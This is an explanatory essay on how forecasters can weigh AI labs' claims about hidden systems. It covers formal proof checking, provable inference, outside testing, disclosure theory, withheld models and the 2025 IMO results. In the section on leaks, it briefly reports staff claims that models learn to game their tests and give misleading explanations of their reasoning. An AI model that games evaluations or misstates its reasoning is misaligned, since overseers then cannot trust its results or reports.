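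Computer-checked proofs can remove much of this risk in mathematics. Lean is a language in which people or models write proofs so that a small program can check every step. If the program accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions, whoever wrote it. The program would reject a proof with a sign error in the middle of the argument, like the one that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts in October. About 45% of the papers in that release came with computer-checkable code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). For the remaining papers, about 400, readers have to check the argument themselves.

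Lean can't check that the formal statement is the one people care about. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a careless translation of a theorem might mean something different from the original. Someone might also write assumptions that nothing can satisfy, such as that *n* is an even prime greater than 2. Lean would then correctly accept a proof of any conclusion about *n*. More generally, Green says that human experts often have to check how a theorem is stated. The statement is usually much shorter than the full proof, but they also need to check the definitions it uses.

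Outsiders can check an output perfectly and still learn little about how the developer got it. Anthropic says that the HAWK attack took about 60 hours and cost $100,000, and that the researcher who guided the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The code would work just as well if a team of specialists had written it. This is a realistic possibility for HAWK, since the attack, as Green notes, extends well-known tools and contains no fundamentally new mathematics. For the AES attack, Anthropic also published the model's reasoning from the session that produced the key idea. This supports the company's account, but outsiders can't confirm that the transcript is genuine or complete. They also can't tell from a correct output how often the model would succeed again.

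Suppose the lab in the running example publishes an output showing that somebody did T, and outsiders confirm it is correct. The lab's claim about its system could still be false, for example because people did the decisive work. If the probability of such a false claim is 0.01 instead of 0.06, the probability that the system can do T rises to 95% instead of 78%. The probability of the fast world rises to 75% instead of 66%, close to the 77% it would reach if we were certain the system could do T.

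### Proof of which model produced an answer

FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic published on 2 November 2026, can prove that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each reply. Anyone who has the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) explains.

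Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. FlashProve proved about 110 tokens per second on one high-end graphics processor. Proving took 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally, but checking a proof took about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, whereas FlashProve would need about 9 seconds.

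FlashProve could not yet prove where a major research result came from, because it handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and a model doing research has to take account of far more than that at a time. Speed would be a smaller obstacle. Mythos Preview wrote a billion tokens during the AES search. If it were as easy to handle as Maverick, one processor could get through that many tokens in about 105 days, and many processors could share the work.

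The prototype also needs a special version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a test on 192 replies that a model had generated in the normal way, none of which matched the special version's top choice at every token. A developer would therefore have to plan for the proof before the model produced its result.

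There are other gaps between a valid proof and the claim a reader might want to verify. Somebody the reader trusts has to confirm which model the fingerprint belongs to, and the proof covers only the tokens the provider chose to check. The fast verification software has no formal guarantee, although it agreed with a slower Lean version on every test. Anthropic warns that its paper, Lean proofs and running code may not match exactly, so people still have to compare them.

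If these limits were overcome, readers could use such proofs to learn some things they can't learn from a published output. They would see the prompt, so they could tell whether it already contained the main idea. They would not see the prompts that failed, or know whether an idea in the prompt came from a person or another model.

The fingerprint would also let outsiders check whether a released model is the one the developer announced, or the one testers examined. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) gives this as a reason to develop the technology. With a fingerprint for o3, users could have seen on the first day that OpenAI had not released the model it announced in December.

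### Outside testers

Testers who can run a hidden model can measure how often it succeeds on fresh tasks they choose. None of the methods above allows this for the model as a whole. How much the public learns depends on the tester's agreement with the developer. Testers usually get only brief query access, and the developer chooses which version they test and can influence what they publish.

A developer's right to block publication does not necessarily make a published success weaker evidence. Suppose a tester has a 0.8 probability of finding that the lab's system does T if it can, and a 0.05 probability if it cannot. If the probability that the system can do T was 78% after the lab's announcement, a published success raises it to 98%. The right to block doesn't change this calculation if there was only one tester and the developer's decision depended only on the result. If there were several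 testers, the developer could choose the most favourable report, and the forecaster would have to allow for that selection.

A developer's right to block results makes silence after a test more informative. If the developer allows every success to appear but blocks 80% of failures, silence is about five times as likely if the system cannot do T. A forecaster who knows that the test took place and sees no result should lower the probability that the system can do T from 78% to 43%. Silence may also have other causes, such as a delay or a security concern, so the drop should usually be smaller. A forecaster who never hears about the test can't make this adjustment.

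Developers also hire outsiders to check a model's output without testing the model. By 2 November, six security firms working for Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 possible flaws found by its models and confirmed 94% as real, according to the company's dashboard. But Anthropic reported most flaws (3,225 of 5,087) to the software's maintainers without this check.

According to the dashboard, the number of fixes, 629 so far, is a more reliable measure than the firms' confirmations. Maintainers can fix a flaw without access to the model, and they have little reason to fix one that isn't real. But the number of fixes will lag behind the true number of flaws because fixes take time.

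The table compares the methods.

| What outsiders get | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Once the developer reveals the document, that it has not changed since the hash appeared | Before then, whether the document contains anything of value |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer has something that passes a stated test | Whether the test and its software are sound, and who or what produced the secret |
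| Working attack code | The attack succeeds on the version tested | Whether it works at full strength, and how the developer found it |
| Proof checked in Lean | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the statement means what people think, and how the developer found the proof |
| Proof of which model replied | A model with a known fingerprint gave this reply to this prompt | Whose fingerprint it is, where the ideas in the prompt came from and how many other attempts failed |
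| Outside test | How often the tested version succeeds on the tester's tasks | Whether other versions do as well, and whether the developer blocked other results |

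## What does it mean when a developer withholds the system or the finding?

Most of these checks need the developer's cooperation, and developers often refuse it. When the system is unreleased, a refusal often doesn't justify concluding that the developer has no good evidence. That conclusion assumes a lab with good evidence would show it, and economists worked out in the 1980s when this reasoning is justified.

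### The argument that silence means bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with closed boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing, or something vague such as "at least three", but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later.

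Suppose buyers at first assume an unlabelled box is average and pay for 50 apples. A seller whose box holds more than 50 would do better to label it. Once buyers realise this, they expect an unlabelled box to hold between 0 and 50 apples, and pay for 25. Sellers with more than 25 would then do better to label their boxes too. Repeating this step pushes the price of an unlabelled box down to nothing. Economists call this process unravelling. A vague label doesn't help the seller either. Buyers will take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

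In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) gets the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but can't misstate them. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to hear only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that no omitted fact is better than the worst one reported. Similarly, if a lab announces what it considers its ten best results, any result it left out is probably no better than the weakest of the ten.

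The argument that a withheld result is probably a poor one works fairly well for the test scores of a released model. If nearly every lab runs the same ten tests and one lab publishes only nine scores, the missing score is probably poor, because the lab could easily have published it and users could have checked it.

This argument works much less well for a hidden system. Grossman assumes that buyers can verify what the seller discloses and know that the seller has the information. Milgrom points out that in his own model buyers can in effect verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which nobody outside an AI lab can do.

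### When the audience doesn't know whether there is anything to disclose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers sometimes withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose disclosure would change the share price but not the earnings. One explanation is that investors can't be sure the managers have a forecast, so a manager who withholds a bad one can look like a manager who has none.

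Suppose, as a simple case, that quality is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and that a sender has evidence of it with probability *q*. Senders with evidence disclose it if the audience would otherwise think worse of them, so they stay silent when quality is below some threshold *t*. A sender exactly at *t* does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) explains that *t* must therefore equal the audience's estimate of quality after silence.

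Two groups stay silent. Senders without evidence make up 1 − *q* of the total, and their average quality is 1/2. Senders who are hiding a quality below *t* make up *qt*, and their average is *t*/2. The audience's estimate is the average over both groups:

*t* = [(1 − *q*)/2 + *qt*²/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qt*]

Multiplying out gives *qt*² + 2(1 − *q*)*t* − (1 − *q*) = 0, and the positive solution is:

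*t* = (√(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)) / *q*

| Chance that the sender has evidence (*q*) | Threshold, and estimate after silence (*t*) | Share of silent senders who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

Without any news, the estimate would be 0.5. Silence lowers it only slightly when the sender probably has no evidence, but sharply when the sender almost certainly has some. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) explains that, for any fixed threshold, silence is more likely to be concealment when the sender is more likely to have evidence.

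A forecaster therefore has to ask whether the lab would have had a result to report. It almost certainly would for a standard test of a model on sale. But outsiders may not know that an unreleased system exists, let alone that anyone has tried it on T. If the lab has said nothing about T, the forecaster should only slightly lower the probability that it has an unreleased system that can do T.

A sender may also have evidence but be unable to disclose it, such as a lab that has agreed with a government to keep a finding secret. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) treats such a sender the same as one with no evidence.

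Disclosure costs also stop the unravelling. If disclosure costs the sender 0.1 on the same scale, senders below 0.2 stay silent even when everyone knows they have evidence. When the cost varies between senders, as in *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a silent sender may have good evidence and an unusually high cost. For dangerous findings, the cost probably rises with the quality of the evidence. A lab could publish a weak attack on a cipher without much worry, but would have good reason to hide one that works.

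### Do people distrust silence enough?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or leave the message blank. Senders earned more when the receiver guessed a high number, and receivers earned more when their guess was close. If receivers treated a blank as average and guessed 3, senders would gain by hiding 1 and 2, and the right guess after a blank would be about 1.5. With complete unravelling, a blank would mean that the number was 1.

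Senders in the experiment showed favourable numbers and hid unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when a number was hidden, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' expectations about receivers' guesses were accurate on average, so those who hid low numbers generally had good reason to expect to benefit.

Forecasters rarely get this kind of feedback, because a lab that hides a poor result seldom reveals it later. They probably make the same mistake as the receivers, at least about products whose makers must have test results. One remedy is to list, before an announcement, the results that the developer of a strong system would be expected to publish, and then check which are missing.

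### Withholding can count for or against a claim

The lab in the running example announced that its system did T, which raised the probability that the system can do T to 78%. The lab now refuses to release it. Suppose, for illustration, that labs in this position withhold 50% of the systems that can do T and 80% of those that can't, because users would soon discover the failure. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.6, and the probability falls to 69%.

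But if labs withhold systems mainly because the systems are dangerous, they might withhold 80% of those that can do T and 20% of those that can't. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and the probability that the system can do T rises to 93%.

A forecaster who finds the two policies equally likely can average their withholding rates, which gives 65% for capable systems and 50% for weak ones. The ratio is then 1.3 and the probability is 82%. With these numbers, withholding supports the lab's claim only if the forecaster gives the danger policy a probability above one third.

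The lab's own explanation is weak evidence, because calling a model too dangerous to release is flattering and easy to do. If labs with weak systems notice that such statements attract attention and start to withhold 60% of those systems, the ratio of 4 drops to 1.3.

A lab with a weak system also gives up less revenue by withholding it, since the system would have earned little anyway. In the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, an action is convincing when those who have the quality in question give up less by taking it than those who lack it. Withholding follows the opposite pattern, so a forecaster should look for other actions that would waste money if the system didn't work.

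| Reason for withholding | What else a forecaster would expect to see | What it suggests about ability |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The developer warns those at risk, pays for protection and lets defenders use the system | Higher |
| Cost | It admits to a high price per task, or later sells a cheaper version | Little change, but few people could afford to use the ability |
| Unfinished product | It gives a release date or describes specific faults | Slightly lower, at least for everyday use |
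| Secrecy towards rivals | It publishes outputs but hides the training method and the model's reasoning | Slightly higher |
| Publicity | It makes vivid claims but refuses even confidential tests | Lower |
| Government request | Officials confirm it, or several companies go quiet about one subject | Higher, if the request is about danger |

Of the possible reasons for withholding, danger and publicity are the hardest to tell apart, because the developer cites danger in both cases. A developer that fears misuse can still let a government institute test the system confidentially or publish a zero-knowledge proof, so refusing both makes danger a less likely explanation.

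Developers often have several reasons for withholding a system or finding. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of hacking risks, but Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* also reports that the company had never formally planned to make that version generally available.

### GPT-2

GPT-2 is an early example of a system withheld because its developer feared it could be dangerous. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019 in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*. It had 1.5 billion parameters and could write fluent paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it released only a version about a twelfth of the size. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

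The full GPT-2 model was better than the smaller versions, but only a little better than the next largest. OpenAI's *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) describes a survey by Cornell University researchers in which people rated the credibility of the models' text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the version half its size scored 6.72. OpenAI also wrote that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

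The lack of misuse doesn't prove the fear was unreasonable, since the delay gave people nine months to prepare. But the case suggests that when a developer withholds a system as dangerous, a forecaster learns more about what the developer believes than about how much harm the system would do.

Outsiders could test the claim without waiting for OpenAI. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. They could do this because OpenAI had published a description of how the model worked, even though it withheld the model itself.

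### The cryptography statement of December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic withheld much more, even the names of the affected algorithms, in their joint statement of 5 December 2026 about weaknesses in widely used cryptography. OpenAI says the weaknesses don't affect the new US post-quantum standards and are no immediate threat to the public.

The hypothesis to test is that at least one of the companies has found a real, previously unknown weakness in cryptography now in use. Several pieces of evidence support it, but they overlap.

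Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) notes that joint statements by the two companies are rare because their chief executives are rivals. Either company could embarrass the other by disputing an exaggerated claim, so their agreement is some evidence for what they say. However, both benefit if people think AI is powerful. They also didn't make clear whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they independently found the same unexpected flaw, each finding would strongly corroborate the other, but if the flaws are different, each is reported by only one company.

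Both companies also plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now. This is expensive, and they would be unlikely to do it just to support a false story. But they would have had to switch eventually because of quantum computers, the government was urging everyone to hurry, and so far the move is only a plan.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published its warning on 2 December, three days before the companies' statement. It had learned of the weaknesses from AI companies, which it said had approached the government to "responsibly disclose recent discoveries", according to ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*. The NSA has specialists who can judge such discoveries, and it called the threat "significant". But the government had been asking for faster upgrades since June, so it had a reason to present the news as strongly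 as it could.

Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency learned of the weaknesses from a US briefing, but if its cryptographers worked through the mathematics, its confirmation is close to an independent check.

Bitcoin relies on elliptic curve cryptography, which the NSA wants people to replace. Bitcoin's price fell from above $59,000 on the afternoon of the NSA's warning to $48,260 two days later, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Why a cybersecurity scare sent bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies down sharply* (2026). If traders thought a confirmed break would destroy 80% of Bitcoin's value, an 18% fall would mean they had raised the probability of a break by about 23 percentage points.

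But the traders had read the same warning as everyone else, so the price gives almost no new evidence to a forecaster who has already counted it. Bitcoin had also lost about 22% in November, when investors were pulling money out of Bitcoin funds over inflation and expected interest rate rises, according to ynet's *נחתך בחצי תוך חודש*. The price later dropped to $40,906, then recovered to around $44,500 after the companies' reassuring statement. This suggests that traders were reacting to public announcements and had no better information.

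The table gives illustrative likelihood ratios for each item, first on its own and then for a forecaster who already knows the items above it.

| Evidence | Ratio on its own | Ratio given the items above |
|---|---|---|
| One company's claim | 10 | 10 |
| The other company's claim | 10 | 3 |
| Earlier migration of their own systems | 3 | 1.5 |
| NSA warning | 10 | 5 |
| British confirmation | 10 | 5 |
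| Fall in Bitcoin's price | 1.5 | 1 |

Multiplying the ratios in the last column gives 1,125, which would raise a prior of 5% to 98%. Someone who treated all the items as independent would multiply the middle column, get 45,000 and end at 99.96%. The weaknesses are almost certainly real in either case, but the second calculation makes the chance that they aren't about 40 times too small.

It is much less clear how serious the weaknesses are, because a modest flaw could have produced nearly all the same evidence. The official reassurances don't help much, since a government trying to avoid panic would have asked for similar wording even if the flaw were severe.

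A few people who know more about the findings have hinted at what they affect. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, said AI companies had briefed him. Asked what was affected, he replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography", according to Gongora, in *Digital security*. That is advice about what to replace, and doesn't mean anyone has broken both systems. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a version of RSA that banks use.

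The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to small specialist teams that cooperate closely with the agency, according to LB.ua's *Криптовалюти дешевшають після попереджень АНБ США про ризики шифрування* (2026). If true, this is some evidence that the weaknesses are serious, because the NSA would have had little reason to stop research that was producing no results.

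The missing details are weaker evidence. The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, so they might have left out the algorithm whether or not the attack was impressive.

### Rumours and leaks

Rumours of a cryptographic breakthrough had been spreading for about a week before the NSA's warning. On 24 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog comment about "many, many rumors" that one or both labs had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. Aaronson didn't know how much to believe them and later crossed the comment out. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* reports that an app developer then posted a rumour that a lab had cracked RSA-2048, and that Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people.

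These people were all passing on what others had told them, possibly all from a single story. A forecaster should count the people who could have known first-hand, and here there may have been only one, or none.

Unintentional traces can be better evidence. After a cryptography workshop at MIT, an organiser changed a session's title from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion", according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. The original title made sense only if there were results to understand, and the organiser had no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

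On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two post-quantum standards. This seemed to explain both the session and the rumours, and the scare began to fade. Two days later the NSA issued its warning about different weaknesses. Lowering the probability of a secret finding was reasonable once the published attack explained much of the evidence. But the probability should have stayed higher than before the rumours, because a lab that had found one weakness was more likely to have found others.

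Outsiders could learn almost nothing from the labs' silence that week. Companies in confidential talks with the government would probably have kept quiet whether they had broken RSA or found something much smaller.

On 24 November, Axios published leaks from more than two dozen sources about internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, where many employees believe that unreleased models are too powerful to release safely, according to Yeni Şafak's *Models seen as too powerful to release*. People familiar with those debates are much closer to the facts than people who repeat rumours online. Employees who talk to reporters also risk their jobs, so they probably mean what they say.

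However, worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The two companies have thousands of employees, so Axios could have found two dozen worried ones even if nearly all the others were calm. The sources are also not independent, since colleagues see the same test results and discuss them.

The sources also complained about problems with control, saying that models learn to game their tests and give misleading explanations of their reasoning. A model can be hard to control without being far more capable than public models, so only part of the leak is evidence about capability.

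Neither company denied having such models in the replies quoted by Yeni Şafak and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn...*. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. The companies know what models they have, so the uncertainty in Dye's theory doesn't explain their silence on this point. Their silence is only mild evidence that the models exist, because companies often refuse to discuss unreleased products.

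The absence of leaks can also be evidence. Suppose an insider would publicly contradict a false announcement of T within three months 20% of the time, and would never contradict a true one. If three months pass without a contradiction, the probability that the lab's system can do T rises from 78% to 82%. The change is small because 80% of false announcements would also go uncontradicted for that long.

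### What staff believe

In October 2026, Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which compares its employees' expectations with the public's. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Some staff work with unreleased models, so they may know something the public doesn't. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply to an AI company and to stay there.

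Job choice alone could explain the whole gap if people who expect such a discovery were 16 times as likely as others to work at Anthropic, because the odds of expecting it are about 10 to 1 among staff and 0.64 to 1 among the public. But most US adults are not potential recruits. If 70% of qualified candidates already expected the discovery, a factor of just over 4 would be enough.

Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. If staff were optimistic mainly because they had seen what hidden models can do, we might expect them to have rated current AI more highly than the public did, unless they considered only public models when they answered.

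A more informative survey would compare employees who use unreleased models with colleagues who don't, such as those in finance or legal. Both groups chose the same employer, so a difference between them would be harder to attribute to job choice. Researchers might still be more optimistic than lawyers for other reasons, so it would be better to ask the same people before and after they get access to a new model.

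According to IBTimes UK, the AI commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the labs began to shift in June 2026, and he attributed this to what they had seen in internal tests. Job choice can't easily explain why people who already worked at a lab changed their minds. A measured shift of this kind would be stronger evidence than the 91%, but Curran's report is informal and covers only people he knew.

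## What does a true result say about the system behind it?

Even a forecaster who is certain that a hidden system did what its developer reported may not know why it succeeded. The system may have more general ability than earlier ones. Or the developer may have trained it for that kind of task, run thousands of copies at once, spent a huge amount on computing power or had experts steer it. The problem may also have been easier than people thought. These explanations lead to very different expectations about what the system can do next.

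### Explaining away

When either of two causes could have produced an effect, learning that one was present usually makes the other less likely. Statisticians call this explaining away. In the earlier wet-street example, the probability of rain was 60%. If a neighbour mentions that the cleaning lorry came past that night, the probability drops back to 20%, because the lorry would have wet the street whether or not it rained.

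Suppose the lab in the running example has proved beyond doubt that its system did T, which puts the probability of the fast world at 77%. Suppose also that progress is fast in that world because systems are gaining general ability, and that in either world there is a 20% chance the lab used an enormous amount of computing power. The table splits the earlier chances of T (0.5 and 0.1) by how much computing power the lab used. The numbers are illustrative.

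| Computing power used on T | Chance of T in the fast world | Chance of T in the slow world | Fast world, given T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.40 | 0.02 | 93% |
| Enormous | 0.90 | 0.42 | 59% |
| Not disclosed | 0.50 | 0.10 | 77% |

If the lab now reveals that it used enormous computing power, the probability of a general advance falls from 77% to 59%, because a lab in the slow world could quite often have done T by brute force. That is still above the original 40%, because even with a huge budget T is about twice as likely in the fast world.

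Heavy spending can also be evidence for the fast world. Suppose a system in the slow world does T 10% of the time however much the lab spends, because it can't make good use of the extra computing power. Learning that the lab spent an enormous amount then raises the probability of the fast world from 77% to 86%. So before discounting a result for its cost, a forecaster has to ask whether an older system with the same budget would have succeeded.

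### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

Forecasters faced this question in July 2025, when unreleased models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours each.

OpenAI's model scored 35 out of 42 by solving the first five problems. It had no internet access or other tools, and three former medallists graded its proofs independently, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. OpenAI hired the graders but published the proofs. Google's model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, solved the same five problems, and the Olympiad's own coordinators marked its answers. Luong and Lockhart (2025) note in *Advanced version of Gemini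 with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that this review did not cover the system or the process behind the answers. The official marking therefore made Google's score more certain without showing how the model had achieved it.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the scores are weak evidence about progress, mainly because of how difficult the problems were. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems. He gave the five that the models solved ratings between 5 and 25, and the sixth a rating of 50. AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. Google had announced in May that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30, and its specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad.

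A model that could solve every problem rated up to 30 and one that could solve every problem rated up to 45 would both have scored 35 points at the 2025 Olympiad. The gold medal has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them, so it doesn't help a forecaster tell them apart. The only harder problem that the contest showed the models couldn't solve was the one rated 50. A year later, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said their models had achieved full marks at the 2026 Olympiad, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

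Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* gave a 5% chance that a language model would either find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, usually the two hardest. Google's and OpenAI's models then both solved problem 3, but it was unusually easy that year. More than 15% of contestants solved it, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years, according to a comment quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Epoch AI had used the problem's number as a stand-in for its difficulty, so it was probably right to revise its views by less than the 5% forecast implied.

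Chen's ratings are limited here too, because they measure difficulty for people. He rated problem 1 the easiest of the six, yet no public model solved it in an independent test by MathArena, which runs AI models on new mathematics contests. OpenAI's and Google's models did solve it, using paragraphs of algebra where Chen needed one sentence of geometry. They therefore made at least one small advance over the public models that the ratings don't show.

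### How much the set-up can add

Public models at first scored well below 35 points. *MathArena* (2025) puts the best one at slightly under 40%, even though each model could write 32 solutions to a problem and choose which to submit. When MathArena repeated this procedure four times with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model solved problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on two others.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, then got much better results from the same models by changing the scaffolding, the program that organises a model's work. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always used up its 32,768 thinking tokens before finishing a problem, and its first drafts were poor. The new program had the model review and improve its draft, then check it strictly and list the errors. The model corrected these and checked the proof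 again. The program accepted a proof only after it had passed five checks.

| Model | Best of 32 solutions | With the new scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

Huang and Yang got these results after the contest and did not say how many times they ran the procedure. In a more convincing later test, MathArena ran their program on a 2025 contest for university students, held after Huang and Yang had published the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the program and 57.7% without it. Someone who saw only the two scores might well have thought they came from different generations of model.

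The mathematician Terence Tao warned against treating AI capability as a "singular quantity", because results vary so much with the resources a system gets and how people report them. He imagined a team leader who lets six students work together on each problem, steers them away from dead ends and hands in only their best solution. Students who might not reliably win a bronze medal under the normal rules could reliably win gold this way. If the team did badly, the leader could also withdraw it without telling anyone.

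Both companies used something like the students' teamwork. Luong and Lockhart describe "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several solutions at once and combines them. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's Noam Brown says his team ran many agents in parallel but declines to explain how.

Whether a forecaster should discount the score for this depends on what is being forecast. An AI company can run many copies of a model on real work, as it can in a contest, so the search across copies is part of what the system can do. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* adds that nearly all school students would still score close to zero with most of Tao's advantages. But a forecaster who wants to know what one copy of the model can do cheaply should discount the score heavily.

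### Was anything new?

Epoch AI did consider the models' reliability a real achievement. Each model could submit only one answer per problem, and neither left a logical gap in any of its five proofs. A model whose submissions are right half the time would get all five right only 3% of the time, compared with 59% for a model whose submissions are right 90% of the time. The result therefore favours the higher success rate over the lower one by about 19 to 1, even though the problems were not especially hard.

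This matters beyond contests because no proof-checking program can verify a proof written in ordinary language. A model that can judge such proofs might also be able to judge other work that is hard to check. In a further sign of this ability, OpenAI's team reported that after a great deal of computing on problem 6, its model answered that it had not found a solution instead of inventing one.

However, a single submission can follow many attempts, since both systems could explore many ideas before answering. Outsiders also had to take OpenAI's word that its model had submitted only once. The later success of Huang and Yang's program suggests that repeated checking can provide much of this reliability without a new model.

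People also disagreed about OpenAI's description of its model as general-purpose. The company's researchers said they had done very little work specific to the Olympiad. But "general-purpose" can mean that the developer's methods also work elsewhere, that the model had no special preparation for mathematics, or that it is equally good at other work.

OpenAI offered the most evidence about its methods. One of its researchers said that the same training system had helped to produce ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest. Brown acknowledged that the company had collected, curated and trained on high-quality mathematical data. There was almost no public evidence that the model was good at anything other than mathematics. The team told Sequoia Capital that the model did even better on problems from the Putnam, but that is also a mathematics contest, for university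 students. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI had seen direct evidence of the model's generality, and asked about its costs and training data.

Google's model sounded more specialised, partly because Google disclosed more. The company gave the model extra training on theorem-proving data, and also provided a collection of high-quality solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems. OpenAI may have used fewer such aids or may have said less about them. A forecaster should average over the possibilities, as with an undisclosed number of attempts. The "not disclosed" row of the first table does this.

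### Two results with disclosed inputs

Developers disclosed much more about two results in 2026. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on a problem about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the function's zeros that matter for the primes lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros do, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%.

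In September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The model proved that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) also reports a similar result for the Euler equations, which leave out friction. Developers had the zeta and Navier–Stokes proofs checked in Lean, so the main uncertainty is how the systems found them.

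| | Zeta bound | Euler | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 60 | Nearly 100 | About 10,000 |
| Time | A day and a half, after a failed first session | About 50 hours | 88 hours |
| Output tokens | 31 million | Not given separately | About 130 billion |
| Cost at $50 per million output tokens | About $1,600 | Unknown | About $6.5 million |

The price in the last row comes from Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which uses the public price of GPT-6 Astra to estimate that OpenAI's whole effort, including the problems it didn't solve, would cost a customer $15 million. Neither hidden model has a public price, and the calculation leaves out the text the agents read. Still, the Navier–Stokes figure fits OpenAI's estimate of "millions of dollars", which Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

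The zeta result cost only $1,600 to produce, so it is hard to attribute to computing power. Thousands of research groups could afford that, and if the same model became available, many people could try similar problems within days. At that price, Anthropic could also have made many other attempts without mentioning them.

Expert guidance doesn't explain the result either, if Anthropic's account is complete. The employee who prompted Claude was not a mathematician. He asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, and later mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". But that encouragement may have mattered. None of the 650 ideas Claude tried in the first session worked, and it succeeded only after he told it to try again. A user who had given up after the first session would have concluded that the model couldn't do it.

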